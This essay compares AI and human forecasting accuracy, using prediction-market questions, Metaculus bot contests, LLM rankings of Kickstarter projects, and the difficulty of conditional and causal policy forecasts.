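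Dominus's figures also show that the market questions are weak evidence for or against parity. The superforecasters were scored on only 57 resolved questions. Given the uncertainty in both scores, the gap between them would have to be about 0.024 to be statistically significant, and it was 0.005. Even a gap as large as the superforecasters' lead over the market would have been too small to detect.

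The market price helps models enormously. The institute ran its own basic models, without web searches, on the same questions with and without it. Dominus reports the results on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100:

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself | 70.9 |

Many of these models are old, but the first row is good evidence that learning from past text was not enough for them to judge current events. They needed recent information, which the price supplied. The superforecasters had the price too, and some mentioned it in their written explanations.

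Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market forecasts. The company says superforecasters did better, partly because they put the chance of a cut in September 2025 at 100% when the market put it in the low 90s. Their advantage on that one decision was small. If the market's forecast was 92%, its Brier score was 0.0064 and theirs was 0. If there had been no cut, they would have scored 1, the worst possible.

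The institute does not seem to have published a separate reply to Good Judgment. In its July announcement, it had already acknowledged the old baseline and the overlapping margins of error, and promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. No results from that round appear to be public yet.

Good Judgment expects a new round to update the old baseline but not change how the superforecasters work. A better test would have teams of superforecasters answer the same questions as AI systems over the same period, and let both revise their forecasts. Researchers would need about 1,300 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.005, if the gap between the two groups varied from question to question as much as the superforecasters' lead over the market did.

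### Bots and professionals on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus has run contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. In one of these, the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, the best AI system came third in the spring of 2026. In the summer Cup, which ended on 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, the Hindustan Times reports. The questions included the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers.

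Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours. It beat systems from four startups that had together raised more than $15 million, so it is unclear how much the startups' elaborate methods helped.

The Cup rewards forecasts that are close to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can check the news all day. The human entrants may also not be the best available. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The forecaster still takes them seriously. He now thinks people often use judgment because the full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

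A second series of contests sets a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen by Metaculus, against a team of the ten best bots. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots answer 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. A score of zero means that the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means that the bots did worse:

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
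|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the last interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 reported there. In July, Good Judgment wrote that the professionals had always led by a large margin, but the two later results show almost no gap.

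The best individual people still seem to forecast better than the best bots. In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals beat all 274 bots. This is a strong result for the professionals, because with so many bots, luck alone should have put some of them at the top. Bots seem to gain more than professionals from being combined into a team, as long as the team is selective. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

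These contests last only a few months, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for the next decade. Astral Codex Ten wrote in November 2026 that top human and AI forecasters had both repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. That summer, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems within the year. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, and one burst of progress can make many related forecasts wrong together. But starting from historical rates, which usually works well, may be a poor method in a field changing this fast, and people who use it would make the same mistake as the models.

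### Ranking new ventures

Felin and Holweg argue that judging a truly new venture takes a human theory of what could work, because past data provide little information about it. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested models on 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training ended. The forecasters ranked the projects by how much money they would raise, and the researchers registered the forecasts before the results were known.

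The language models and the people all worked from the same anonymous project summaries of about 500 words. Each of the 19 models made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of projects in both orders. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons, with each manager making three. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without computers.

The researchers measured the correlation between each predicted ranking and the real one:

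| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers together | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and the best of 19 models is more likely to have done well by luck than the best of three investors. A second test, on 26 projects, included no human forecasters. The models' correlations were somewhat lower in that test, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the best.

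Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. In Blattberg and Hoch's study, averaging managers' forecasts with a model's improved the forecasts, but those managers could know things that the model did not. The investor had read only the same summaries as Gemini, so including the investor's ranking mostly added errors.

The managers did much better by another measure. Their top five projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the best investor. Several models also scored above 83%. But two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the money that went to the five most successful, so this measure depends mostly on whether a forecaster picked those two.

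Thirteen of the 30 projects were physical products, and the rest were apps, websites or other software. The eight that raised the most were all physical products. A simple rule in the spirit of Meehl would be to always prefer a physical product to software, and to toss a coin when both are of the same kind. This rule would have put about 69% of the pairs in the right order, which is as good as the best investor but well below Gemini. It has an unfair advantage because it was chosen with hindsight, but the result suggests that past patterns could help a forecaster considerably with these ventures, even though each product was new.

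The study therefore counts against a broad claim that only people can judge new ventures. It does not test whether a model could have thought of the ring or the vacuum cleaner, because people had already invented the products and the models only had to predict how the public would respond within a few weeks. Csaszar and colleagues accept that ventures in a new industry might be different. Felin and Holweg's main example, the Wright brothers, was also a much harder case because leading experts had dismissed the idea they pursued. To test Felin and Holweg's claim fairly, researchers would have to ask people and models to propose ventures, fund proposals from both, and count the failures as well as the successes.

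### Forecasting what a policy would change

A government deciding on a policy needs to know what would happen with and without it. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens first. For example, a forecaster might give a 40% chance that crime in Louisiana will rise if the state repeals its 2024 parole law, and a 47% chance if it does not.

Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the two conditions comes true. If the state repeals the law, the 40% forecast can be scored but the 47% forecast can't. A forecaster could do well on many such questions and still be wrong about which policy is better. Prediction markets also have a practical problem, because they must refund every bet whose condition is not met.

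Even two accurate conditional forecasts can give bad advice. Suppose legislators are more likely to repeal the law if crime is already falling, and there is an even chance that it will be. The other figures are also invented:

| Before the vote | Chance of repeal | Crime rises later, with repeal | Crime rises later, without repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime is falling | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Crime is not falling | 20% | 70% | 60% |

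Repeal makes a rise in crime 10 percentage points more likely in both rows. But most repeals would happen while crime was falling, so the overall chance of a rise is

with repeal: (0.5 × 0.6 × 30% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 70%) / 0.4 = 40%

without repeal: (0.5 × 0.4 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8 × 60%) / 0.6 = 47%

These are the two forecasts above. Both are correct, but a legislator who relied on them would think that repeal reduces crime. A causal forecast would compare the outcome if the state repeals the law regardless of the trend (50%) with the outcome if it keeps the law regardless of the trend (40%).

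Astral Codex Ten describes how AI systems could make causal forecasts by forecasting every combination of the relevant facts and then comparing cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people to forecast but feasible for a program. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

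However, adding more facts does not always help. As in the prison course example, holding fixed something that the policy itself changes can hide part of the policy's effect, so choosing the right facts requires knowing what affects what.

There is little evidence on how well AI systems make conditional forecasts. About a year before the November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood what a condition was. Its researchers told Astral Codex Ten that AI systems were probably still worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters, but would not guess how the systems compared with an ordinary intelligent person. The researchers are preparing a new test and expect results within months.

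The institute is using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilizations, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it from the same point many times. If a city survives in 60 of 100 games with a wall and in 45 of 100 without one, the wall raises its chance of survival by about 15 percentage points. The researchers can then score a forecast of that effect directly. They can't do this for a real law, because a state either repeals it or keeps it, so they see only one of the two outcomes.

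Success at Freeciv would not show that a system could forecast the effects of a parole law, because the game has fixed rules, which may be described in the model's training data. AI systems and superforecasters could instead forecast the results of randomized trials still under way. This test would cover only policies that someone is willing to try in a trial, but it would score the kind of forecast that a decision-maker needs.
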